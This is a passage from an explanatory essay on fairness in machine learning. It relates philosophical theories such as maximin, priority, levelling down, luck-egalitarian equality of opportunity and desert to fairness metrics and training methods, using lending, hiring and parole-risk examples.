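Maximin, priority and the utilitarian total are "optimization-type" theories, which means that whether the bank satisfies them depends on what else it could have done. The same auditor therefore couldn't say whether it had satisfied any of them. If the bank's engineers had found a fifth rule that gives (6, 5.3), then (5.4, 5.2) would no longer satisfy maximin, even though nothing had changed for any borrower.

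So an institution that commits to maximin or priority has to disclose the alternatives it considered, which gives it an incentive to consider few. It also has to decide what counts as an alternative. A bank may compare only different thresholds on its existing model, or it may also consider collecting better records or setting aside more money for loans. Including more alternatives makes the standard harder to meet and the claim to have met it more convincing. Equality and sufficiency are much easier to audit, which may help explain why fairness software so often measures gaps.

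### The levelling-down objection

Under strict equality, the best rule is (4, 4), even though both groups would be better off under (5.4, 5.2) or (7, 5). This is levelling down, and it is a practical problem in machine learning. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) observe that most researchers define fairness as reducing gaps between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and warn that many current fairness measures suffer from levelling down.

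Suppose a screening tool finds 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. Raising the lower rate may require better data or more follow-up tests, whereas developers can always lower the higher rate by discarding some of the tool's warnings. Either change can satisfy a constraint that the rates be equal. If the tool ends up finding 70% in both groups, it misses 20 more cancers in every 100 in the better-served group and finds no additional cancers in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints, which apply a sufficientarian threshold to a rate. For example, the tool could be required to find at least 85% of cancers in every group. However, a tool that flags more patients to meet the minimum will usually raise more false alarms.

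Their criticism seems right about the form of the standard metrics, which all demand equality. How much harm results depends on how large a gap is tolerated and which models are available. In the four-rule example, accepting a gap of 0.2 instead of zero is enough to avoid levelling down. But Baumann's 2025 thesis identifies situations in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

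Parfit aims his version of the objection at people who think inequality is bad in itself, whom he calls telic egalitarians. If they are right, removing an inequality must be good in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would be good in one way, because it would end the inequality between the sighted and the blind. A natural disaster that ruined the rich and helped nobody would also be good in one way. Many people find both conclusions absurd.

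The usual reply is that equality is only one value among several, as nearly all egalitarians believe. A pluralist can say that (4, 4) is better than (5.4, 5.2) in terms of equality, much worse in terms of welfare, and worse overall. Parfit grants that pluralists needn't recommend levelling down, but thinks they still have to say there is something good about it. Parfit (2012) later argues that we should reject a theory that is wrong about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

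Temkin accepts the implication but argues against the assumption behind the objection, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He calls this assumption the Slogan and argues that we already reject it in other cases. Many people think it bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even when making the wicked less happy would benefit nobody. A policy that leaves a depleted world to future generations may also affect who is born. If the people living in that world would never have existed without the policy, it may be worse for none of them, yet it seems to have made things worse. If the Slogan is false, we can say that undeserved inequality is unfair, and in that respect bad, even when it harms nobody. Temkin also reports Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians should be wary of the Slogan themselves, because the extra moral weight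 they give to a benefit isn't extra welfare for anyone.

Another way out is what Parfit calls the deontic view, which holds that inequality is unjust only when somebody wrongly causes or maintains it. Its supporters can say that worse-off people have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. The view fits automated decisions fairly well, since people choose a bank's lending rule. Parfit illustrates a drawback with an example in which half the world is at 100 and half at 200, neither half knows the other exists, and the alternative is everyone at 140. If nobody caused the inequality, a deontic egalitarian has no complaint about it. A prioritarian can still prefer 140 for everyone, and with the formula above will do so whenever k is more than 1.5.

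O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible egalitarian views are neither purely telic nor purely deontic, and that we have to say how inequality can be bad before we can decide where it matters. On such a view, a gap in lending might matter because it leaves one group dependent on another, while a gap of the same size in something trivial might not matter.

Most of this disagreement matters less to a designer than it seems to. Parfit and Temkin would both tell the bank not to choose (4, 4) when it could have (5.4, 5.2). They disagree about whether the bank would lose anything by rejecting (4, 4). The objection is therefore much more damaging to a constraint that requires equality regardless of what else is lost than to egalitarian philosophers, few of whom ever demanded this.

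To prevent levelling down, Baumann and colleagues suggest combining equality with a floor for each group, set at what that group would have had without any fairness requirement. This makes it impossible to level down the better-off group, but it can also protect that group's whole advantage. If the bank would otherwise have chosen (10, 3), the floor for group A is 10, which excludes all three of the other rules, including (7, 5). A weaker safeguard excludes only rules that leave every group worse off than some available alternative. Here, that removes only (4, 4).

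### Training for the worst-off group

Computer scientists have developed several methods that aim to help the worst-off group, though most measure how well off a group is by how often, or how badly, the model errs about its members. The best known is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. It looks for the model that minimises the highest group error. Diana and colleagues (2021) treat this as a game between a learner, who trains the model, and an adversary. The adversary in effect keeps adjusting k by putting more weight on whichever group the model currently serves worst, and the learner retrains with the new weights.

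Measuring the worst-off group by its error has an odd consequence when some groups are simply harder to predict. Suppose a crude baseline model errs on 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and the lowest errors any model could reach are 30% and 10%. The developers have three models to choose from:

| | Error, A | Error, B | Highest error | Largest regret | Smallest share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
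| Model X | 32% | 19% | 32% | 9 points | 10% |
| Model Y | 36% | 15% | 36% | 6 points | 50% |
| Model Z | 38% | 13% | 38% | 8 points | 60% |

Group DRO selects Model X. Group A has the highest error whatever the developers do, so only its error counts, and group B gets almost nothing from the new technology. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) instead compare each group's regret, the gap between its error and the lowest error it could have had. This selects Model Y. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats the problem as bargaining and compares the share of its possible improvement over the baseline that each group gets. This selects Model Z, in which A gets 60% of its possible improvement and B gets 70%.

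All three methods help the worst-off group, but they don't all pick out the same group. Under Model X, group A is worse off if we measure error, and group B is worse off if we measure missed opportunities. The choice of measure depends on whether people have a claim to accurate predictions or to a fair share of the progress that a new model makes possible. Rawls's principle concerned the prospects of the least advantaged in society as a whole, so it doesn't settle which measure to use for a single model.

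Maximin sometimes produces equality. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that when resources are scarce, and outside certain degenerate cases, the maximin rule gives every group the same true positive count, meaning the same share of its members who both qualify and receive the resource. The proof takes a rule with unequal counts and constructs another with a higher minimum, which shows that the unequal rule wasn't maximin.

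This is a different kind of equality from equal true positive rates. In the earlier groups of 100 applicants, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay. Suppose the bank can identify them perfectly but has money for only 48 loans. Maximin gives 24 loans to each group, so 40% of the repayers in A and 80% of those in B get one. Equality of opportunity gives 32 loans to A and 16 to B, so 53% of the repayers in each group get one. The bank makes 48 good loans either way. The choice between them depends on whether group B as a whole has a claim to as many good loans as group A, or whether only individual repayers have claims.

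Other researchers avoid levelling down by searching only the Pareto front, the set of models for which reducing one group's error would increase another's. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) presents BADR, a method that adjusts the weight on each group's error to find the model on the front that does best on a chosen fairness metric. In the lending example, the front contains every rule except (4, 4), and the most equal rule on it is (5.4, 5.2). The paper's experiments compared BADR with four other training strategies on six measures of unfairness, including demographic parity, equalised odds and a measure of individual fairness. The results for BADR and minimax training clustered at the fair end, and both methods did better on all six measures than uniform sampling or fitting the model to one group. So training for the worst-off group can also narrow gaps that it doesn't directly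 target, at least on the datasets tested.

A group's error may also be high because the developers have few records of its members. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes the weight a planner places on a group's errors, which is a moral choice, from the amount of data about that group, which affects how well the planner can estimate the model. The two are easy to confuse when developers "upweight" a group, but developers can collect more records from a group without deciding that its errors matter more. A bank with few past borrowers from group B could collect more data first and leave k unchanged. Baumann and colleagues caution that better data won't remove inequalities in society, so the bank may still have to choose between options like (10, 3) and (7, 5) once its predictions are as good as it can make them.

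## Writing equality of opportunity as a formula

Equality, priority and sufficiency concern how well off people end up, while equality of opportunity also concerns why they end up that way. An auditor who learns only that two groups ended up at 7 and 5 can't tell whether their opportunities were equal, because the gap might come from discrimination or from how hard people tried. The economist Roemer (2002) points out in *Equality of opportunity* that a formula for this ideal requires more information than a list of outcomes. It also requires information about what caused them, and people disagree about which causes are acceptable.

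### Four readings

In *Four Conceptions of Equal Opportunity*, the philosopher Arneson (2018) distinguishes four interpretations of equal opportunity and finds all of them contestable. Heidari and colleagues draw on Arneson's work to ask what different interpretations would require of a decision system.

On the libertarian reading, an employer may use any model it likes, even one that takes race or gender as an input, as long as it doesn't use force, steal or commit fraud. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) objects that this isn't equal opportunity, since it equalises nothing. The objection seems right, because the libertarian reading, written as a formula, contains no fairness constraint.

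The formal reading requires the employer to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues equate this with removing sensitive features from the data. Arif Khan and colleagues add that a test must be equally valid for every group. They give the example of the SAT, a US college admissions test that overestimates students who can afford a lot of preparation and underestimates those who can't. A model that doesn't use family income as an input but relies on these scores would fail the formal standard.

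Even a valid test can leave opportunities very unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* retells Bernard Williams's story of a society that opens its warrior class to anyone strong enough, although only the rich can feed their children well enough to become strong. Arif Khan and colleagues add that winning one competition helps people win the next. For example, an applicant with a poor credit score gets a loan at a very high rate, defaults because of the rate, and has a worse score next time.

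Rawls's reading deals with the warriors by requiring equal prospects for people with the same talent and willingness to use it, whatever their social class. This is mainly a demand on schools and families, since a model that scores job applicants can't change their upbringing. Arif Khan and colleagues observe that computer scientists have therefore reinterpreted Rawls to mean that a selection process should measure talent and motivation and ignore whatever reflects an unequal start. But class also affects which talents people develop and how hard they try. Measuring only inborn talent would avoid this problem, but inborn talent isn't enough to qualify someone. For example, a tall, athletic person who has never played basketball isn't well qualified for a basketball team.

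Luck egalitarians go further and accept only differences that come from choices people are responsible for. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes two applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. A luck egalitarian might rate the second-language applicant higher, since the same score probably took more ability or effort. Binns also notes that egalitarians disagree about whether natural talent is itself a matter of luck.

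### Drawing the line between circumstance and effort

Heidari and colleagues borrowed the distinction between circumstance and effort from economics, where it is central to Roemer's model. The model adds a third influence on a person's outcome, policy, which is whatever the decision-maker controls. People with the same circumstances form a "type". Heidari and colleagues apply the distinction by sorting the features in a dataset into circumstance and effort. They count as "effort" everything a person is accountable for, which on Rawls's reading includes talent.

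No learning algorithm can do this sorting. Records may show that parents' education predicts repayment, but not whether applicants should be held responsible for it. Heidari and colleagues leave that decision to stakeholders and experts in the field, and assume in their mathematics that somebody has already made it.

In two of Roemer's own calculations, the choice of circumstances greatly changed the result. With the economist Julian Betts, Roemer worked out how the United States should have divided its school budget in the late 1960s, about $2,500 per pupil, to equalise young men's opportunities to earn. With parents' education as the only circumstance, spending would have ranged from $1,110 per pupil for the most advantaged type to $5,360 for the least. Racial inequality would hardly have changed, with Black men making up 35.3% of the lowest-paid fifth instead of 38.1%. When race also counted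 as a circumstance, spending would have ranged from $679 per pupil for white pupils with well-educated parents to $16,260 for Black pupils whose parents had more than ten years of schooling. In a separate study, treating IQ as a circumstance raised the ideal Dutch tax rate from 47% to 70%.

### Equal effort or equal rank

Write F(u | c, e) for the distribution of utility among people with circumstances c and effort e. It covers the whole spread of their prospects and not just the average. Heidari and colleagues give two definitions:

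- Rawlsian: F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e) for any two circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e.
- Luck-egalitarian: F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π) for any two circumstances and every rank π, where π is a person's position in the effort distribution of their own type.

The second definition comes from Roemer, who argues that the distribution of effort within a type is a fact about the type, for which no member is responsible. Suppose effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but lower than three-quarters of those in the advantaged type. Roemer therefore counts two people as having tried equally hard if their efforts have the same rank within their own types.

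Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Gender is the circumstance, and years of education stand for effort.

| | Years of education | Rank within gender |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd |

The Rawlsian definition requires equal prospects for Alice and Bob, who both have 5 years of education. The luck-egalitarian definition requires equal prospects for Alice and Ben, and also for Anna and Bob, but it allows the employer to give Bob a worse job than Alice despite their equal education. An employer would have to give all four applicants the same prospects to satisfy both definitions.

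Neither definition requires that more effort lead to better prospects. An employer could satisfy both by holding a lottery, so anyone who thinks effort should be rewarded needs a further principle, such as desert.

Comparing effort by rank also makes sense only if the circumstance explains the difference between the groups. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer compares Jack, from an advantaged type, with Jill, from a disadvantaged one. Both are at the 60th centile of their type's income distribution, so they count as having tried equally hard even if Jack studied for many more hours. Roemer accepts that this comparison is sensible only with a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

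Arif Khan and colleagues compare the rank method to grading apples against apples and oranges against oranges, and complain that it gives no guidance on choosing between the best apple and the best orange. The definition does imply that Alice and Ben should get equal chances. But an employer with one vacancy usually wants to know which of them would do the job better, and can't tell that from their ranks.

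### Luck egalitarianism as a constraint on lending

The rank definition can constrain the bank in the earlier example, where 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B would repay. Suppose the benefit is a loan, the circumstance is group membership, and applicants' effort is ranked within their group by how likely they are to repay. Applicants at the same rank must then have the same chance of a loan.

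Averaging over all the ranks gives equal approval rates, so any bank that meets this constraint also satisfies statistical parity. But the constraint is stricter than parity. Hardt and colleagues complained that a bank could satisfy parity while choosing applicants carefully in group A and by lottery in group B. That bank would violate the rank constraint.

The rule makes lending decisions less accurate even when the bank can predict repayment perfectly. If the bank keeps making 94 loans, it must give 47 to each group, and 17 of those in group B go to people who will default. It could avoid these defaults by lending only to the top 30 in each group, but then it would turn away 30 people in group A who would have repaid. Arif Khan and colleagues object on practical grounds that banks need customers who will repay, not customers who would have repaid in luckier circumstances.

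Borrowers have reason to object too, since a loan they can't repay may leave them worse off. Roemer's examples are mostly of goods such as schooling and medical care, which can directly improve a disadvantaged person's prospects. The rank method seems better suited to a training programme or a subsidy than to an ordinary loan.

### From the definitions to the standard metrics

To connect the definitions to the usual metrics, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as a − e. Here a is the utility the person actually receives, and e is the utility that their effort alone would justify. A fair model gives people with the same e the same prospects of advantage, whatever their group. Different choices of a and e then produce different metrics, where D is the decision and Y the true label:

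| Metric | Actual utility, a | Effort-based utility, e | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | D | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | (D − Y)² | 0 for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | D | Y | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | Y | D | Luck-egalitarian |

For equalised odds, the derivation goes like this:

1. Set a = D and e = Y, so that advantage is D − Y.
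2. Among people who would repay, Y = 1. Their advantage is 0 if the bank approves them and −1 if it refuses.
3. Among people who would default, Y = 0. Their advantage is 1 if the bank approves them and 0 if it refuses.
4. The Rawlsian definition requires the same distribution of advantage in both groups at each value of Y. Since advantage at a given Y depends only on the decision, approval rates must match among repayers and also among defaulters. This is equalised odds.

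Predictive value parity swaps the roles of Y and D, setting a = Y and e = D. An approved applicant's advantage is 0 after repaying and −1 after defaulting, and a refused applicant's is 1 if they would have repaid and 0 if not. Equal prospects then mean that repayment rates among approved applicants are the same across groups, which is predictive parity, and that the share of refused applicants who would have repaid is also the same.

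The step that makes this second result luck-egalitarian is questionable. Heidari and colleagues argue that because the prediction takes two values, there are only two ranks, "approved" and "refused". But the bank approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. Someone halfway down their group's ranking gets a loan in group A and a refusal in group B, so two people with the same rank in Roemer's sense have different predictions. The proof works only if everyone with the same prediction counts as having the same rank, and then it compares people by prediction and doesn't use Roemer's ranks. The result differs from the Rawlsian one in that "effort" now depends on the model, which the Rawlsian definition rules out.

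### Whether the assumptions are plausible

Equalised odds is Rawlsian only if the true label represents what people are accountable for. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels may reflect past injustice, and Binns's discussion of college admissions suggests that they can also reflect present injustice. If a college is racist or sexist, some students will do badly there for reasons outside their control, and a model trained to predict success will wrongly attribute their poor results to the students themselves.

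Equal accuracy rests on a stranger assumption, that every error is the same kind of advantage. Heidari and colleagues point out that it treats an employee who earns more than their effort justifies the same as one who earns less.

Heidari and colleagues defend holding people accountable for a prediction with the example of drink-driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash, because which of them crashes is largely luck. The analogy with credit is weak, though, because drivers usually choose to drink, whereas a credit score may depend on many things the applicant never chose.

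Their other example is an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so a model advises them whether they are likely to pass, based on how they have studied. Passing is the benefit, and the advice has no value in itself. If students are responsible for how they study, the right standard is predictive value parity, which means that students whom the model expects to pass should be equally likely to pass whatever their race. The example is persuasive because the model only gives advice. A bank's prediction determines who gets the money, so it is hard to argue that the decision has no value to the applicant. Even in the course, a student with two jobs may have had little choice about how to study.

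In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari later dropped the assumption that only effort can justify unequal outcomes. Under their principle, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects depending on their group. This makes the formula more widely usable, but someone still has to specify those features.

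### An experiment with invented utilities

Heidari and colleagues also proposed a new measure and tried it on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 101 features for each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. Their model predicted the rate of violent crime, reversed so that a higher score meant a safer neighbourhood. They supposed such predictions could affect policing, property values and investment. They compared neighbourhoods where most residents were not Caucasian with the rest.

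They set a neighbourhood's utility at 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ if most residents were Caucasian, and at 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y otherwise, where y is the actual score and ŷ is the predicted one. They then trained a model to maximise the average utility of the worse-off group while keeping prediction error below a limit. A comparison method, designed to make the groups' errors similar, quickly closed the gaps in over- and underprediction but left the worse-off group with very low average utility. Their own method raised this average as they relaxed the error limit, but the gaps also grew.

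The result illustrates that similar errors don't guarantee good outcomes, but it is weak evidence about real neighbourhoods. Heidari and colleagues made up the utility functions for the purpose, and they judged their method by the same quantity it maximised. Oddly, if every prediction were perfectly accurate, these functions would make the majority-Caucasian neighbourhoods the "disadvantaged" group, because their utilities would be at most 1 while those of all other neighbourhoods would be at least 1.

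The experiment didn't use ranks either. Roemer's usual formula finds the worse-off type at each rank and then averages over the ranks. Heidari and colleagues averaged over each whole group before comparing, an alternative that Roemer also lists, with no strong preference between them. The two can disagree, as in this example with two policies and two ranks:

| | Group 1, low and high rank | Group 2, low and high rank | Lower group average | Average of the lower outcome at each rank |
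|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 2 and 10 | 5 and 7 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Policy Q | 4 and 7 | 5 and 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Comparing whole groups favours P but hides the gap between 2 and 5 at the low rank, while comparing rank by rank favours Q. Maximising the lower group average is the maximin formula from the previous section, which gives effort no separate role.

### Later attempts to measure effort

The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) found no earlier work that operationalized luck egalitarianism, but it overlooked the 2018 proposal. Several researchers have since tried to measure effort directly instead of using a label or prediction as a proxy.

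Some of this work concerns recourse, the steps a rejected person can take to get a different decision. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) uses Roemer's types, on the assumption that circumstances affect both a person's starting score and the effort they make to improve it. It compares how much effort advantaged and disadvantaged groups make for each decision reversed over 20 rounds.

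*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) requires the smallest effort that would get a rejected applicant approved to be equal, on average, across groups. If rejected applicants needed 3,000 more in income on average in group A and 6,000 more in group B, the disparity would be 3,000. However, this average can mislead because it leaves out applicants once they are approved. Suppose group B has two rejected applicants, who need 1,000 and 11,000 more. If the bank lowers its income requirement for them by 1,000, the first is approved and the second now needs 10,000 more. Both are better off, but the group's average has risen from 6,000 to 10,000.

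These measures estimate what an applicant would have to do in the future. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) instead measures what people have already done, by multiplying a person's systemic disadvantage, such as childhood poverty, by their improvement over time on a relevant feature. If two people each raise their savings by 1,000 and one has twice the disadvantage score, that person counts as having made twice the effort. An experiment with lay people, set in criminal justice and personal finance, supported taking improvement over time into account. Choosing the disadvantage score is still a moral judgement about how much harder one person's life has been than another's.

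### Whether effort can be separated from luck

Arif Khan and colleagues argue that effort and circumstance cannot be separated. They imagine a child from a circus family who has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard. The family notices and provides more training, which encourages the child to practise more. The child's success comes from both circumstance and effort, and cannot be accurately divided between them.

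Roemer replies that the rank method doesn't require such a division. It compares the child only with others from similar families, so the effects of family background that they share cancel out. The method also doesn't require anyone to observe effort. If greater effort leads to better outcomes, and effort explains every difference within a type, a person's income rank within that type is also their effort rank.

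The second condition is plainly false, as Roemer admits. Illness, chance meetings and unrecorded disadvantages all count as effort under this method, and Roemer concedes in a footnote to the 2002 paper that it is "wanting in not distinguishing between luck and effort". He argues that the error runs in a known direction, because the method holds people responsible for too much and so leads to policies that compensate the disadvantaged too little. Since even parents' education alone justified spending almost five times as much on some pupils as on others, Roemer concludes that policymakers can act without settling exactly where responsibility begins.

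In the later paper, Roemer adds that each society should apply its own view of responsibility, and that researchers should reduce the role of luck by measuring more circumstances. Roemer would also count as circumstance everything a person does before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16. A lender or employer that accepted this couldn't hold applicants responsible for their school record at 15.

Measuring more circumstances quickly becomes difficult for a single institution. Three circumstances with two levels each and two with four levels each make 128 types. A country with a million people would have about 8,000 people in each type on average, but a bank with 10,000 past borrowers would have about 78. Critics also object that asking about people's circumstances is intrusive. Roemer answers that a health ministry can study a random sample and then fund the same treatments for every patient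 with a given illness. But a bank that ranks applicants within their types has to know every applicant's circumstances.

Roemer accepts that philosophers can construct cases the method gets wrong, but replies that social scientists only need to be approximately right. This defence is reasonable for a school budget, which can help a disadvantaged group even if the method misjudges some of its members. It is less convincing for a decision about one person. If a bank refuses a loan to someone whose income fell because of an unrecorded illness, it has treated bad luck as lack of effort, and that person still has a complaint even if the bank is right about the average applicant.

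## Writing desert as a formula

Desert theorists object to equality of opportunity because it doesn't require anyone to reward hard work, and they think people who have earned a benefit should get it. The desert principle, written as one of Kuppler and colleagues' distribution rules, gives person X amount R of a resource if and only if X deserves it by virtue of having attribute Y, the desert base. This Y may differ from the label a model predicts.

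Desert differs from entitlement, which comes from rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a grandfather who leaves everything to a rich, disrespectful grandchild and nothing to a poor, caring one. The rich grandchild is legally entitled to the money, but the poor one may deserve some of it. Similarly, an applicant who meets a bank's published criteria is entitled to a loan, but whether they deserve it depends on whether the criteria are good.

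### Measuring the gap

For Kuppler and colleagues, justice means making the absolute difference between what people deserve and what they have as small as possible. This requires a number for what each person deserves, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Even with such numbers, the formula may not settle much. Suppose two workers deserve bonuses of 30 and 10, but the employer has only 20 to give:

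| Split | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 200 |
| (15, 5) | 15 + 5 = 20 | 250 |
| (10, 10) | 20 + 0 = 20 | 400 |

The sum of the gaps is the same for all three allocations. Minimising the sum of the squared gaps favours (20, 0), which leaves each worker 10 short. Someone who thinks each worker should get the same fraction of what they deserve would choose (15, 5) instead.

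The formula also treats getting too much as no better than getting too little. If Jones deserves 20 units of welfare and has 100, destroying 80 of them would close the gap, which is a form of levelling down. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a formula that avoids this by subtracting the gap from the person's welfare. Jones's score is then 100 − 80 = 20 before the surplus is destroyed and 20 − 0 = 20 afterwards, so destroying it brings no improvement. If Smith deserves 10 and has 0, giving 10 spare units to Smith also scores higher under this formula than giving them to Jones. Giving them to Jones would score higher under a simpler formula that multiplies each person's welfare by the welfare they deserve.

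Many goods can't be divided. For these, *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) replaces the gap with a ranking. A bank with ten loans and 100 applicants gives the loans to the ten with the best repayment history. The bank doesn't have to say how much anyone deserves, but the ranking doesn't show that the tenth-ranked applicant deserves a loan or that the eleventh doesn't.

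### What can make someone deserving

When people produce something together, the usual desert bases (contribution, effort and sacrifice) can lead to different shares. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagines dividing $10 between Alice, who put $3 into a joint project, and Bob, who put in $2. Dividing by contribution gives Alice $6 and Bob $4. Suppose, though, that Alice worked for only $1 of her money and got the rest by luck, while Bob worked for all of his. Dividing by effort then gives Alice about $3.33 and Bob about $6.67. Leben calls the first rule libertarian and only the second one desert, whereas Kuppler and colleagues count both as desert.

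Kuppler and colleagues also require a desert base to be something we can judge as good or bad. A postcode might predict repayment very well, but living there is neither good nor bad, so it can't make anyone more deserving.

It is disputed whether people must also be responsible for their desert base. This condition fits the idea that rewarding people for their actions treats them as responsible beings. But restaurant guests who were served spoiled food deserve compensation, even though they weren't responsible for what happened. Kuppler and colleagues argue similarly that women may deserve more help from an employment agency because they face discrimination. Requiring responsibility also makes contribution a doubtful desert base, since contribution depends partly on natural talent. If the requirement is dropped, desert can overlap with need.

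Many philosophers hold that a person can deserve something only for what is already true of them, which is why punishing people before they commit a crime seems wrong. Kuppler and colleagues, however, allow future contributions as a base for desert. In their example, a university department interviews the 10% of candidates with the highest predicted h-index, a measure of publications and citations, so candidates get interviews partly for papers they haven't written. The department could also use the same prediction in a rule based on need, by giving career support to the 10% of its staff with the lowest predicted h-index.

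### Merit-based definitions of fairness

Computer scientists have mostly dealt with desert under the name of merit, meaning how good a candidate is for a given purpose. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) describes two definitions based on merit. One, which Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016, forbids favouring a worse candidate over a better one. The other, calibrated fairness, requires selecting people in proportion to their merit. Suppose a bank has $50,000 to lend to two applicants and measures merit by their chances of repaying, which are 90% and 60%. The first definition allows any split that gives the better applicant at least half. The second requires giving the better applicant $30,000 and the other $20,000.

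The first definition is weak because it never requires favouring the better candidate, so a lottery satisfies it. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) develops the definition for algorithms that learn as they choose, and presents it as a minimal guarantee. The definition assumes that a person's features accurately reveal their quality, and it isn't guaranteed to correct past inequities or biased data.

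Other formulas define merit differently. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) measures it by how much each person is expected to add to the value of the selected set. A person's merit then depends on who else the employer chooses, since a team of programmers might gain more from a designer than from another excellent programmer. In the paper's experiments, imposing statistical parity made selection less meritocratic. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) instead ranks candidates within their own group, much as Roemer ranks effort, so that a candidate is never chosen over one with a higher relative rank.

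All of these need a measure of merit, and the usual ones can be misleading. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) proposes that an admissions officer state openly how likely different levels of merit are, given an applicant's test score and family wealth. Other people could then challenge those assumptions much more easily than if they were hidden in an algorithm. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) raises the concern that a selection rule that is fair in any one year might still produce unfairness over generations, because a college place brings lasting advantages.

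### Whether equal-opportunity metrics presuppose desert

Kuppler and colleagues (2021) argue, roughly, that metrics based on equality of opportunity suit only allocations that depend on deservingness, and that they fail when the aim is equality, sufficiency or priority.

Statistical parity prevents differences between men and women from affecting a decision. This makes sense if people should get only what they are responsible for and sex is a matter of luck. A desert theorist may accept both claims. But when an employment agency distributes training by need, parity can leave out women who need a place, as in the earlier example. It makes no difference whether these women are responsible for their situation.

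Kuppler and colleagues think everyone has the same claim to a correct prediction, but equal true positive rates allow mistakes to be more common among people with one label than among people with the other. They conclude that error-rate metrics lack a reasonable justification, which seems to rule them out even for allocations based on desert.

That seems too strong. If a bank wrongly predicts that a deserving applicant will default, the applicant is denied a loan as well as an accurate prediction. When the label is a genuine desert base, comparing true positive rates shows how often deserving people in each group get what they deserve. The more convincing claim is the narrower one that an institution distributing by need has no obvious reason to compare only people of equal merit.

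### One classifier under several principles

Leben applies several principles to one invented tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending before a parole decision:

| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, rated high-risk | 270 | 90 |
| Would reoffend, rated low-risk | 20 | 50 |
| Would not reoffend, rated high-risk | 30 | 10 |
| Would not reoffend, rated low-risk | 280 | 50 |
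| Total | 600 | 200 |

An egalitarian who looks only at the designers' intended results would approve of the tool, because it rates half of each group high-risk, and 90% of the people it rates high-risk in each group would reoffend. An egalitarian concerned with compensating victims would look at prisoners who would not reoffend. Among them, the tool wrongly rates 17% of Black prisoners and 10% of white prisoners high-risk, so it fails this second standard.

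Leben suggests equality of opportunity as the broadest test of desert. The tool fails this test too, because among prisoners who would reoffend, it rates 93% of white prisoners high-risk but only 64% of Black prisoners. This time white prisoners have the complaint, since they are less likely to escape a high-risk rating that they are assumed to deserve. A desert theorist could instead require equal ratings for prisoners with the same number of previous convictions, or adjust for privileged backgrounds. The invented data include neither convictions nor backgrounds, so they don't show whether the tool would pass these tests. Leben's main objection to desert is the familiar one that effort can't be properly separated from luck.

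The libertarian test treats the share of each group that would reoffend as its "contribution", and the tool fails only if it enlarges the existing inequality. Those shares are 48% for the white group and 70% for the Black group. Leben's formula compares ratios, and the tool fails by that measure because the Black reoffending rate is about 1.4 times the white rate, while the rate of wrongful high-risk ratings is 1.7 times as high. The tool would seem to pass if the formula compared differences, because the gap in wrongful high-risk ratings is only 7 percentage points and the gap in reoffending is 22.

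Consequentialists need more information to judge this tool, because they have to assign utilities to its outcomes and compare it with the alternatives. Leben invents the utilities, such as +300 for detaining someone who would reoffend and −200 for detaining someone who would not, and gives extra weight to some outcomes for Black prisoners. A utilitarian would choose the classifier with the highest total utility, and what Leben calls a prioritarian would apply maximin.

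### The deserved decision as a hidden variable

Often the only available label is a past decision, which may have been unfair. A model that learns to predict whom an employer called for interview will also learn the employer's prejudices. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose instead to predict the decision each person deserved. Nobody can observe this decision, so they treat it as a hidden variable and the recorded decision as a distorted measurement of it.

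Write D for the recorded decision and D* for the deserved one, with 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one. The method rests on three main assumptions:

- Once the relevant features are fixed, D* doesn't depend on group. Two applicants with the same relevant features have the same chance of deserving an interview, whatever their race.
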